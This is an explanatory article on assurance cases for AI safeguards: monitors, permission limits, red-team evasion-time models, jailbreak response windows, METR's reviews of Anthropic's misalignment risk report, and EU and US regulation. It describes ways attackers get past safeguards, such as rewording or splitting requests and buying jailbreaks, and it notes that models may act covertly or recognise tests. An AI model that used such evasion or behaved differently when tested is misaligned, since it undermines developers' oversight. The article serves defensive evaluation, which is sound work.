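Simple monitors tend to be overcautious. In one experiment, researchers made a learned driver overlook a parked obstacle in its lane. It crashed in all ten runs without a monitor and never crashed with one. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the learned driver finished all ten runs alone but only one with the monitor, because the monitor could not tell the lanes apart and braked. Letting the monitor use the learned driver's lane detection raised this to seven.

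Bansal and colleagues prove that this change preserves the protection against overlooked obstacles as long as the lane detection is correct. They treat lane and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. However, both come from the same network and sensors, so bad weather could disrupt both at once. The car might then overlook an obstacle and also place it in the wrong lane. The researchers acknowledge that if both functions fail, the risk is higher than with the original monitor.

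### Limits on what an AI agent can do

Permission limits can constrain an AI agent in a similar way. Suppose an agent can pay bills only through a small program that allows $50 a day to recipients on a fixed list. If the agent can't change the limit or the list, no text an attacker uses to mislead it can cause a loss of more than $50 a day. The developer has to verify the payment program, not the language model. Yang mentions several designs of this type, including one that checks an agent's privileges for each tool and its settings. In *SAGE*, a faulty classifier cannot grant access to protected functions because the system contains no path for it to do so.

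Rate limits, like Face ID's limit on failed matches, need no judgement about individual attempts. They help online only if an attacker can't get more attempts by opening more accounts.

All these limits apply to things that a simple program can measure, such as a distance, a sum of money or a number of attempts. No such program can measure harm that lies in the meaning of a text. Recognising instructions for making a weapon in any wording or language requires another learned classifier, which may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. Rate limits offer little protection if one answer is enough to do harm, and an agent with permission to email colleagues can still send them something dangerous.

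Access limits can help with text if they apply to a whole model. A company can offer its most capable model only to approved customers, which requires no judgement about individual requests. The safety claim then depends on how well the company chooses its customers and protects their accounts. The drawback is that nobody else can use the model. If the model is open to the public, the company still needs learned safeguards, and the evidence for them has to come from attacks on the complete system.

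## Building the argument from evidence to claim

The results of attack tests are hours spent, success rates and lists of jailbreaks, but a developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know the risk. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true in a stated setting. If the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. An assurance case sets out every step from the test results to the conclusion, so that a critic can identify any step that fails.

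### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test report, according to Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Most claims are too large for one piece of evidence, so the author splits them into sub-claims. A small case for a request classifier might look like this:

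- Claim: in use, the classifier misses at most 5% of prohibited requests.
  - Sub-claim: in a test, the upper confidence bound on its miss rate was below 5%. Evidence: the test report.
  - Sub-claim: the test requests resemble those that users send. Evidence: a comparison with logged requests.
  - Sub-claim: the tested classifier is the one in use. Evidence: matching cryptographic fingerprints of the weights.

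An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without supporting it, such as that users will keep making the same kinds of requests. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Philosophers call it an undercutting defeater if it removes the evidence's support for the claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, if the test requests had leaked into the training data, the test would no longer support the claim, though the claim could still be true. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log showing that the classifier missed a tenth of last month's prohibited requests.

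### Assurance 2.0

Many assurance cases contain steps in which the sub-claims make the claim above them likely but do not guarantee it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls for every step to be deductive, meaning that the claim must be true if its sub-claims are. This usually requires an extra "side claim" that the list of sub-claims is complete. In the small case above, the side claim would be that nothing else could make the test misleading. Writing it down makes it easy to see that it is false, because a grader that overlooks half of the missed requests would also make the test misleading. The case therefore needs a fourth sub-claim, about the grader.

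Bloomfield and Rushby consider an assurance case finished when its writers have dealt with every doubt they know of and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. The writers can accept a small remaining doubt, but they have to record it and say why they accept it.

Evidence also has to distinguish the claim from its opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several measures of how well it does so. One popular measure compares $p_1$, the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, with $p_0$, the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

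$$\text{weight} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1 + p_0}$$

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for worthless evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. Take the claim that an expert would need at least a week to find a universal jailbreak, and the evidence that a group of testers found none. If the claim is true, the testers will find nothing with a probability of, say, 95%. Unskilled testers might also find nothing 80% of the time if the claim is false, which gives a weight of 0.09. Skilled testers might miss an easy jailbreak only 5% of the time, which gives 0.9. (Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements such as "low" and "high" instead of numbers, because the question is useful even when nobody can supply the probabilities.)

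Combining confidence across a whole case is harder. If every step is deductive and the pieces of evidence are independent, the confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each piece. With 20 pieces at 95% each, the product is only 36%. Without independence, the safe method is to add up the doubts, and 20 doubts of 5% leave no guaranteed confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence and found that each could give implausible results after small changes to its inventors' examples. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute probabilities from their method mean little and are useful only for comparisons.

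A simpler method is to count how many defeaters the author has resolved. An author who has found ten defeaters and resolved nine writes 9|10, as *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains. The count is easy to check, but it treats all defeaters as equally important. A case at 9|10 still fails if the unresolved defeater is fatal, and an author can improve the ratio by listing trivial doubts and resolving them.

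### AMLAS

Assurance 2.0 applies to any kind of system. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is specific to machine-learning components. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages with 17 activities. At the end of each stage, developers fill in a ready-made argument pattern with their own evidence, and together the filled-in patterns form the safety case. For the request classifier, the stages might produce the following:

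| Stage | What the developer has to argue |
|---|---|
| Scoping | The classifier's job is to stop prohibited requests before the language model receives them |
| Safety requirements | Limits on missed attacks and false alarms are strict enough for that job |
| Data management | The training and test data suit those limits |
| Model learning | The chosen model and threshold meet the limits in the developers' own tests |
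| Model verification | The classifier also meets them on data that the developers did not use |
| Deployment | It still works inside the complete system, including when a reply is late or missing |

The second stage turns an ordinary safety requirement into one that a model can be trained and tested on. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car 50 metres from a crossing has to identify pedestrians in their correct position. For the model, this becomes a rule that every box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would fit. The developer also needs a limit on missed pedestrians, because a model that overlooks a pedestrian draws no box and so doesn't break this rule. AMLAS includes a separate activity for catching such gaps.

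*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties to check at the data stage: relevance to the conditions of use, accuracy of the labels, balance between kinds of example, and completeness. A model for a security camera that runs day and night, for instance, needs images from both. If verification later finds that the model fails in some conditions, developers may have to return to an earlier stage to collect new data or revise the requirements.

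*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, built using AMLAS, and reports that the method calls for 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

AMLAS covers only the learned component. It assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct and leaves the proof of this to a separate, larger case. It also concentrates on models trained once on labelled examples, though Imrie and colleagues have adapted it to models that learn by trial and error. The method starts from hazards in an operating environment, so a developer using it for a security control has to include attackers in the description of that environment. Otherwise, the data can be relevant, balanced and complete for ordinary users and still contain nothing that an attacker would send.

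### From harmful requests to evasion times

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind distinguish two safety cases against misuse. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm. If the model is able to, the developer has to use attack tests to argue that the safeguards are sufficient. Shah and colleagues note that such tests can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

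*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to argue from evidence to claim. Its example is a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm through one particular route. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts only attempts on which the novice spends more than two weeks.

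The developer first asks experts on the threat to write a set of harmful requests that covers each phase of an attack, in the proportions an attacker would need. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer uses safer substitutes and has to show that the safeguards treat both alike. The people who build the safeguards never see the set, so they cannot tune the safeguards to it.

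The developer then pays a group of people, called a red team, to try to get the system to answer the requests. Testers may reword a request, split it up, buy jailbreaks on black markets and start with whichever request looks easiest. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The result is a curve for each tester that shows how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time.

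Account bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer measures them separately. The main team keeps its accounts, but the developer adds a time penalty for each ban the system would have imposed. Another team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. If a tester spends 40 days finding wordings that work and would have been banned four times, and a new account takes five days, the safeguards have delayed the tester by 60 days.

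Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test. This can greatly overestimate the time a tester would need. For example, if the first 30 requests take a tester 20 days, extending the curve at the same rate gives 60 days for all 90. But if the tester spent those 20 days finding a reusable method, the other 60 requests may take hardly any extra time.

### The uplift model

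Sixty days of delay matters only if it makes attackers give up. Clymer and colleagues therefore combine the delay with an estimate of how long attackers are willing to keep going. Their uplift model, which estimates how much the assistant adds to existing risk, uses these quantities:

- $a$ is the expected number of attempts per year, and $D$ the expected damage from a successful one.
- $T$ is the time an attacker invests, which varies between attackers and has probability density $f_T(t)$.
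- $p(t)$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds after time $t$. There is one such curve without the assistant ($p_{\text{none}}$), one with an assistant that has no safeguards ($p_{\text{pre}}$) and one with the safeguarded assistant ($p_{\text{post}}$).
- $Q$ is the number of harmful requests a day that an attacker would make if nothing blocked them.
- $E(r)$ is the total time an attacker spends evading safeguards to get $r$ requests answered. It comes from the red team's curves.

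The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk without any assistant:

$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}} \tag{1}$$

$$R_{\text{none}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt \tag{2}$$

$$R_{\text{post}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt \tag{3}$$

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right) \tag{4}$$

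Each integral averages the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience. Equation 4 shifts the success curve to the right. An attacker who makes $r$ requests reaches the same chance of success as without safeguards, but $E(r)$ later. (A text version of the paper has $p_{\text{pre}}$ in equation 2. That must be a slip, since the risk without an assistant cannot depend on how well the assistant works.)

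### A worked case

The inputs in this example are invented. An attack plan needs answers to 90 requests, and an attacker makes three a day, so the plan takes 30 days with an unprotected assistant. Safeguards add 60 days, bringing the total to 90. Without any assistant, the plan takes 140 days. Of the people who begin an attempt, 40% would persist for 30 days. After that, the number still working falls by about 3.4% a day, which leaves 5% at 90 days and about 1% at 140.

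Ten people a year begin an attempt. Those who complete the plan have a one in ten chance of success, and a success causes $1 billion of damage. The integral then reduces to a multiplication:

$$R = 10 \times 0.1 \times \$1\text{ billion} \times P(T \ge \text{days needed})$$

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Expected damage per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 140 | 1% | $10 million | – |
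| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 40% | $400 million | $390 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 5% | $50 million | $40 million |
| Universal jailbreak removes the delay | 30 | 40% | $400 million | $390 million |

If the developer's limit is $50 million of added damage a year, the safeguarded assistant meets it. If equation 2 used $p_{\text{pre}}$, the uplift would be $50 million minus $400 million, and the assistant would appear to prevent $350 million of damage a year.

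This calculation needs $E(r)$ to be a whole distribution, not just an average delay. Suppose half of the attackers need 10 days to evade the safeguards and the other half need 110, so the average is still 60 days. Since 28% of attackers persist for 40 days and 1% for 140, about 14.5% complete the plan instead of 5%, and the expected damage is $145 million. The attackers who need only 10 days account for nearly all of that damage. A developer should therefore be wary of any red-team report that gives only an average time.

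A universal jailbreak that everyone can use removes the delay and raises the expected damage eightfold. It also helps attackers who are already partway through. If evasion slows every request equally, an attacker on day 45 of 90 has half of the answers and needs only 15 more days instead of 45. All attackers already at work move three times as fast, so the annual rate of damage rises from $50 million to $150 million on the first day. Over the first 30 days, the chance of a successful attack is about 4%, nearly as high as in a full year with working safeguards.

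Clymer and colleagues simulated this situation with their own example inputs. The risk took three months to cross the limit after the jailbreak appeared, so they consider it enough for the developer to improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month. With the inputs above, a month would be too long. How quickly a developer has to respond after release therefore depends on how long the plan takes, which is an expert estimate.

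### The claim at the top

Clymer and colleagues then assemble the case. In shortened form, it reads:

- The assistant does not raise this class of risk above the limit.
  - The only way it could do so is by helping novices along the route that the experts studied.
  - While the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the risk along that route stays below the limit.
    - The developer corrects any dangerous deployment within a month.
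    - The evaluations do not underestimate the risk forecast for a month ahead.
    - The current forecast is below the limit.
  - The safeguards stay in place and remain effective.

The longest branch supports the claim that the evaluations do not underestimate the risk. Its subclaims are that the requests are representative, the safeguards tested are no stronger than those in use, the testers are better than the average novice, and the model behaves in tests as it does in use. The evidence that the testers are motivated is that they earn large bonuses for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the company.

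In the outline, the claim that the current forecast is below the limit is supported only by the remark that it "follows from the definition of the risk threshold". A definition can't show that, so a real case would need the uplift model's output here, with its uncertainty.

### Nine assumptions

The uplift model has six stated assumptions and the jailbreak simulation has three more. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the first six are false but say that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk. Their own evidence for this is expert assessment. Developers could also test each assumption more directly, for example in trials where novices work on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones:

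| Assumption | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|
| Novices need at least two weeks to succeed | Time that trial participants need with an unrestricted model |
| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | Police and incident records; dates of account bans |
| Attempts are independent | A search of logs and forums for attackers who share methods |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | Success rates of participants with and without the assistant after equal time |
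| Attackers make the same requests in the same order despite safeguards | A comparison of participants' requests with and without safeguards |
| Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more | Trials with different daily limits |
| After safeguards fail, the assistant is as useful as one without safeguards | Answers obtained through a jailbreak, graded against unrestricted answers |
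| Progress depends only on the chance of success so far and on the assistant in use | Participants who receive full access halfway through, compared with others at the same point |
| A jailbreak does not change how many attempts begin, or when | The number of flagged requests before and after a jailbreak becomes public |

The fifth assumption is hard to make conservative. An attacker whose request is blocked may find the answer in a library instead of spending days rewording the request. Suppose that in the worked case, the 30 most heavily guarded requests account for 40 of the 60 days of delay, but a textbook supplies the same answers in ten days. The delay falls to 30 days, about 14% of attackers persist, and the expected damage is $140 million instead of $50 million. A developer could correct for this by having red-team members use whichever source is quicker.

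The ninth is also doubtful, since a widely reported jailbreak could easily attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

### Expert guesses, testers and quick attacks

In the worked case, the conclusion depends on a guess. The added damage stays within the limit as long as no more than 6% of attackers persist for 90 days. The estimate was 5%, but no survey of experts could reliably distinguish 5% from 7%. Seven of the 20 pieces of evidence in the outline by Clymer and colleagues consist wholly or partly of expert assessment, including all the evidence that the uplift model is conservative.

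Clymer and colleagues call the model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. That is right if the alternative is an unstated guess about the same quantities. The model also shows which guesses matter most, and developers can use it to compare two versions of a safeguard with the same inputs. But its dollar figure is too unreliable to decide a close case. Choosing pessimistic values for every input avoids false reassurance, but Clymer and colleagues warn that a developer who is too pessimistic will keep raising false alarms.

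The testers may also differ from real attackers. One claim in the case is that red-team members are more competent on average than individual novices. The average is a weak standard, because an expert with no interest in causing harm may publish a jailbreak that thousands of novices can copy. To address this, Clymer and colleagues would keep testing after release, give testers months to search, and add a public bounty. Shah and colleagues suggest handicapping the safeguards, for instance by loosening their thresholds, and telling testers exactly how the safeguards work. They would also keep the red team separate from the safeguards' developers so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. These measures make it stronger evidence when testers find no jailbreak, though nobody knows how large a handicap would make up for having a thousand times as many attackers as testers.

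Adjusting the inputs does not help when an attacker needs only a few answers. If the 30-day plan in the worked case needed three requests instead of 90, the same safeguards would add two days instead of 60. About 37% of attackers would still complete the plan, compared with 40% without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues accept this limit and leave open the question of how to address harms that happen too fast for a developer to respond. A developer who faces such a threat has to rely on other measures, such as restricting who can use the model.

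Confirmation bias affects every part of a case, because the people who write it usually want its top claim to hold. They choose the experts, the requests and when to stop looking for problems. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a "countercase", in which a different team argues that the top claim is false. This team has the easier task, since it needs only one strong defeater, just as an attacker needs only one weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby also value competent outside reviewers but note that they usually come in late and only occasionally.

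### A reviewer who agreed with the conclusion

METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (acting against their developer's intentions). The argument has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Others are that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed and that safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm. Claim 7, that the analysis of threats is sufficient, plays the same role as a side claim in Assurance 2.0. Anthropic also lists defeaters that it has not fully resolved, for example that models may recognize tests more often than believed.

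In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. In Assurance 2.0 terms, the evidence had little weight because it might have looked much the same if the claim had been false.

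Whether a reviewer's conclusion carries over to a more capable model depends on which branch of the argument persuaded them. If they accepted it because the safeguards work, it may still hold for a more capable model with the same safeguards, but if they accepted it because the current model is not capable enough to do much damage, it no longer holds. A summary that reads only "reviewer agrees that risk is low" omits which reason persuaded them.

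Access to Anthropic's internal report also let the reviewers find a defeater that readers of the public version could not have found. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But the reviewers relied entirely on the internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusion during Anthropic's checks.

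An earlier Anthropic report had a similar mismatch between conclusion and evidence. In May, METR (2026) had found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. For the August report, METR had much more access to internal data on this subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

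Giving assessors more access did not make the reasoning easier for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say which kinds of evidence were missing. Readers therefore have an independent opinion on the top claim, but they have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's for much of the supporting argument.

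## Keeping an assurance claim valid after release

An assurance case, like a certificate, describes a system as it was on a particular day. It can become wrong because someone discovers a new attack, as Roche did with the Infineon chips, or because the developer changes the system. Even if the system stays the same, the case can become wrong if people start using the system differently. The filter in the earlier example misses 1% of ordinary attacks and 41% of an unusual kind. When the unusual kind makes up a tenth of all attacks, the filter misses 5% overall. If that share rises to a quarter, it misses 11%.

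### When someone finds a flaw in a certified product

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) contains the rules for the EU's Common Criteria scheme. A certificate lasts at most five years unless a national authority approves a longer period. Until it expires, the company that holds it must look out for vulnerabilities, including those in components from other suppliers, and publish a way for outsiders to report them. It then has to deal with each potential vulnerability in steps:

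1. The company records the vulnerability and analyses its effect on the certified product, with an attack-potential score where the scoring rules apply.
2. If the product probably no longer matches its certificate, the company sends a report to the certification body.
3. If an attacker of the strength named in the certificate could exploit the flaw, the company proposes a fix. If no fix is possible, the certification body withdraws the certificate.
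4. The certification body reviews the fix. It can confirm the certificate, withdraw it, or replace it with one that has a different scope or a later expiry date.

Whether a flaw puts a certificate at risk depends on the certificate's level. *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro) sets out which flaws count as residual at each level. A flaw that requires a High attack potential to exploit is residual at AVA_VAN.4, so the certificate stands, but at AVA_VAN.5 the company has to fix it. On the rough score given earlier, EUCLEAK would not be residual at AVA_VAN.5, so a chip that cannot receive new software would lose its certificate.

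Researchers and vendors published about 40,700 vulnerabilities in 2024, so scoring every one takes a lot of work. Malacario and colleagues at Italy's national cybersecurity agency propose estimating attack potential automatically from public severity ratings. This could help sort the list, but severity ratings also reflect how much damage a flaw does, which attack potential doesn't measure.

A company may take as long to analyse a vulnerability as the danger allows, but it has at most 30 days to propose a remedy if its product breaks the scheme's rules in some other way. The certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend this to a year in total. During a suspension, the company must inform buyers and stop advertising the product as certified. Authorities check at least 4% of certificates each year, chosen by risk. If they chose 4% at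 random each year, a certificate would have about an 18% chance of being checked in five years.

An unchanged product may need reassessment because attackers have improved. The laboratory that did the original evaluation repeats the vulnerability analysis and reuses any results that still apply. This saves money, but a laboratory that overlooked a weakness once may well overlook it again.

### Patches and the certified version

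Under the scheme, every product a company sells as certified must be strictly identical to the one the laboratory evaluated, and a security patch makes it different. A minor change needs only a maintenance report, but a major one needs a re-evaluation. Under definitions the European Commission added in December 2025, a minor change does not harm the assurance behind the certificate, while a major one might. Fixing an exploitable vulnerability counts as major, and several minor changes can add up to a major one. Eurosmart objected that the draft definition covered only negative effects and wanted it to include any significant change, even an improvement.

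Customers would remain exposed if every patch had to wait for a re-evaluation. A company can therefore have its patching procedure certified along with the product. If a flaw has critical effects, the company may then release the patch at once and send it to the laboratory within five working days. This exception is sensible, although it means customers temporarily run software that no laboratory has checked.

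Learned safeguards can change far more often. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly found jailbreaks. If the EU scheme applied, most of these updates would probably count as major changes, since they fix exploitable weaknesses. By the end of a three-month evaluation, the developer would have released about 90 updates to the version being tested.

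For a system that keeps changing after release, it makes more sense to certify the updating process, including the tests that each new version has to pass. Similarly, under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems that keep learning after release need no new assessment for changes that the provider set out in advance and the first assessment covered. But a sound process doesn't show that the current version resists attack, so someone still has to keep testing that version with attacks.

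### Noticing that a safeguard has weakened

Reading random samples of traffic reveals very little about missed attacks. The classifier in the earlier illustration allows about 990,000 requests a day, 5 of which are prohibited, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 200,000 allowed requests to expect to find one miss.

Logged near misses are more useful. If one filter blocks a request that another filter let through, the operator learns of a weakness before it does harm. The logs can also provide an estimate of how many attacks got past both. If filter A catches $n_A$ attacks, filter B catches $n_B$, and $m$ of these are the same attacks, the total number is about

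$$N \approx \frac{n_A \, n_B}{m}$$

Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, from the number of tagged fish in a second catch. The formula assumes that the filters fail independently. Suppose 1,000 attacks arrive, each filter misses 50, and 17 get past both, as with the correlated filters in the earlier example. Each filter catches 950 and both catch 917, so the estimate is 984 attacks. Together the filters catch 983, so the operator would conclude that about one attack got through, when 17 did.

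Drift detection compares current inputs with those used in testing, for example by language, length or the share of scores just below the threshold. It can show that the users have changed, but not whether the miss rate has risen. It is also unlikely to detect a single attacker who sends 20 requests a day among a million.

Red teams and bounties can find weaknesses that no user has exploited yet. The developer in the example by Clymer and colleagues also buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice to afford. The price itself can show that an assurance case is out of date, for example if the case assumes that a jailbreak takes weeks of effort but a working one sells for $500.

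### What carries over to the next version

Some evidence about the old version of a classifier still applies to the new one. Let $\delta$ be the share of prohibited requests that the old version blocks and the new one lets through. Then the miss rates satisfy

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + \delta$$

A developer can estimate $\delta$ by running the new version alongside the old one before switching over. Suppose the old version blocks about 10,000 requests a day and the new one would allow 300 of these. Any prohibited request that only the new version misses must be among the 300, and people can read all of them. If the 300 include two of the day's 100 prohibited requests, the miss rate has risen by at most two percentage points, apart from sampling error.

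This works for ordinary traffic, but an attacker who learns what those two requests have in common can send more like them. Evidence about attack effort therefore carries over less well. If testers spend 50 hours on a retrained safeguard and find no universal jailbreak, the zero-failure bound shows only that the average search time is at least about 17 hours, even if testers spent 1,000 hours on the old version without finding one. The earlier test is still a reason for optimism if little has changed, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate how much weight to give it.

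Developers can rerun known attacks automatically after each update to check whether an old weakness has returned, since retraining may alter any response. These regression tests provide little evidence about new attacks, especially if the system was trained on the known ones, so developers should keep some known attacks out of the training data.

How much to repeat depends on which evidence a change undermines:

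| Change | Evidence that still applies | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | Limits on missed attacks, because everything blocked before is still blocked | False alarms |
| Looser threshold | Stored scores, from which the developer can recalculate both error rates | Attack tests |
| Retrained classifier | The test requests and known attacks, but not their results | Both error rates and attack tests |
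| More capable model behind the same classifier | The classifier's scores on old requests | Capability tests and attacks on the whole system |
| New tools or new kinds of users | Results for the old tools and users | Threat analysis, then tests with new requests |

Replacing a model with a more capable one can make an unchanged classifier less effective. For example, requests in a cipher that the old model could not read were harmless. If the new model can read the cipher, those requests become attacks that the classifier may never have encountered in training.

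### How quickly a developer has to respond

Finding a new weakness helps only if the developer can correct it before someone uses it to cause harm. In one simulation, novices begin attacks at random times, and the risk crosses the developer's limit three months after a universal jailbreak defeats all safeguards, so Clymer and colleagues, who ran the simulation, consider a correction within one month soon enough.

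However, the two periods start at different times. The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's month begins only when an evaluation reveals the problem. If discovery takes $d$ days, correction takes $r$ days and the risk crosses the limit after $L$ days, the developer needs

$$d + r < L$$

With $L = 90$ and $r = 30$, the developer has to discover the jailbreak within 60 days. A criminal group could keep a jailbreak secret for longer, but it would then help fewer attackers than the simulation assumes.

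Quicker attacks leave less time. Suppose ten people a year begin an attack and none of them gives up. The table shows how many attacks would start after the jailbreak appears and finish before the developer corrects it:

| Days an attack takes with the jailbreak | Corrected after 3 days | After 30 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

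If publicity makes ten times as many people try, the figures in the table rise tenfold.

The argument can fail even for a slow attack if the attacker collects the answers quickly. In the uplift model, novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more. But someone who expects a jailbreak to stop working has good reason to ask every question on the first afternoon and save the answers. A correction a month later would not stop that person, even if carrying out the plan took a year.

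Restricting access is usually faster than improving a safeguard. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the model returned almost three weeks later with a new classifier. A developer whose model could enable quick harm therefore needs someone with the authority to shut off access within hours. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before release.

### What the law requires

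Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed this duty, partly because technical standards were late. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to keep old designs. Face unlock on a phone is unlikely to count as high-risk, because the list excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity.

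Under Article 42, authorities must presume that a system with an EU cybersecurity certificate meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the certificate covers them (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 42*). A certificate for the chip that stores face data, for example, would not cover attacks with a mask. An amendment in July added another way to show compliance, through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 42* gives the start date as 2 August 2026, which the postponement does not change. The presumption therefore already applies, although the duty it helps companies meet does not yet apply. The certification schemes may also change, since the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) proposes to replace the law behind them.

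Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial tests, but it sets no passing standard. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55.

Since 2 December 2026, a narrower EU rule has barred companies from selling some AI systems unless they maintain "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The rule covers systems that can foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The safeguards must also correct observed or reported misuse. The European Parliament and Council explain that adequate safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Evidence gathered at launch may therefore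 not be enough a year later.

US states have focused on plans and reports. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the laws in New York and California, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

| Rule | Applies from | Plan or report | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
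| EU AI Act, Article 15 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy figures in the instructions for use | An "appropriate level", with no number |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | Record of attack tests | Tests required, but no pass mark |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | No minimum strength for safeguards |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No minimum strength for safeguards |
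| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | Depends on what the auditor tests |

California's law leaves developers to explain how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new public report. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a developer that discovers a universal jailbreak before anyone gets hurt usually won't have to report it.

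An auditor could check whether a developer followed its own plan, or could attack the safeguards directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how rigorous an audit was, from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The AVA_VAN levels for smartcards instead indicate how strong an attacker a product can resist, so an AAL-4 audit could conclude, with high confidence, that a safeguard is weak. If a safeguard changes every day, continuous verification also covers the current version, whereas an annual audit can be up to a year out of date.
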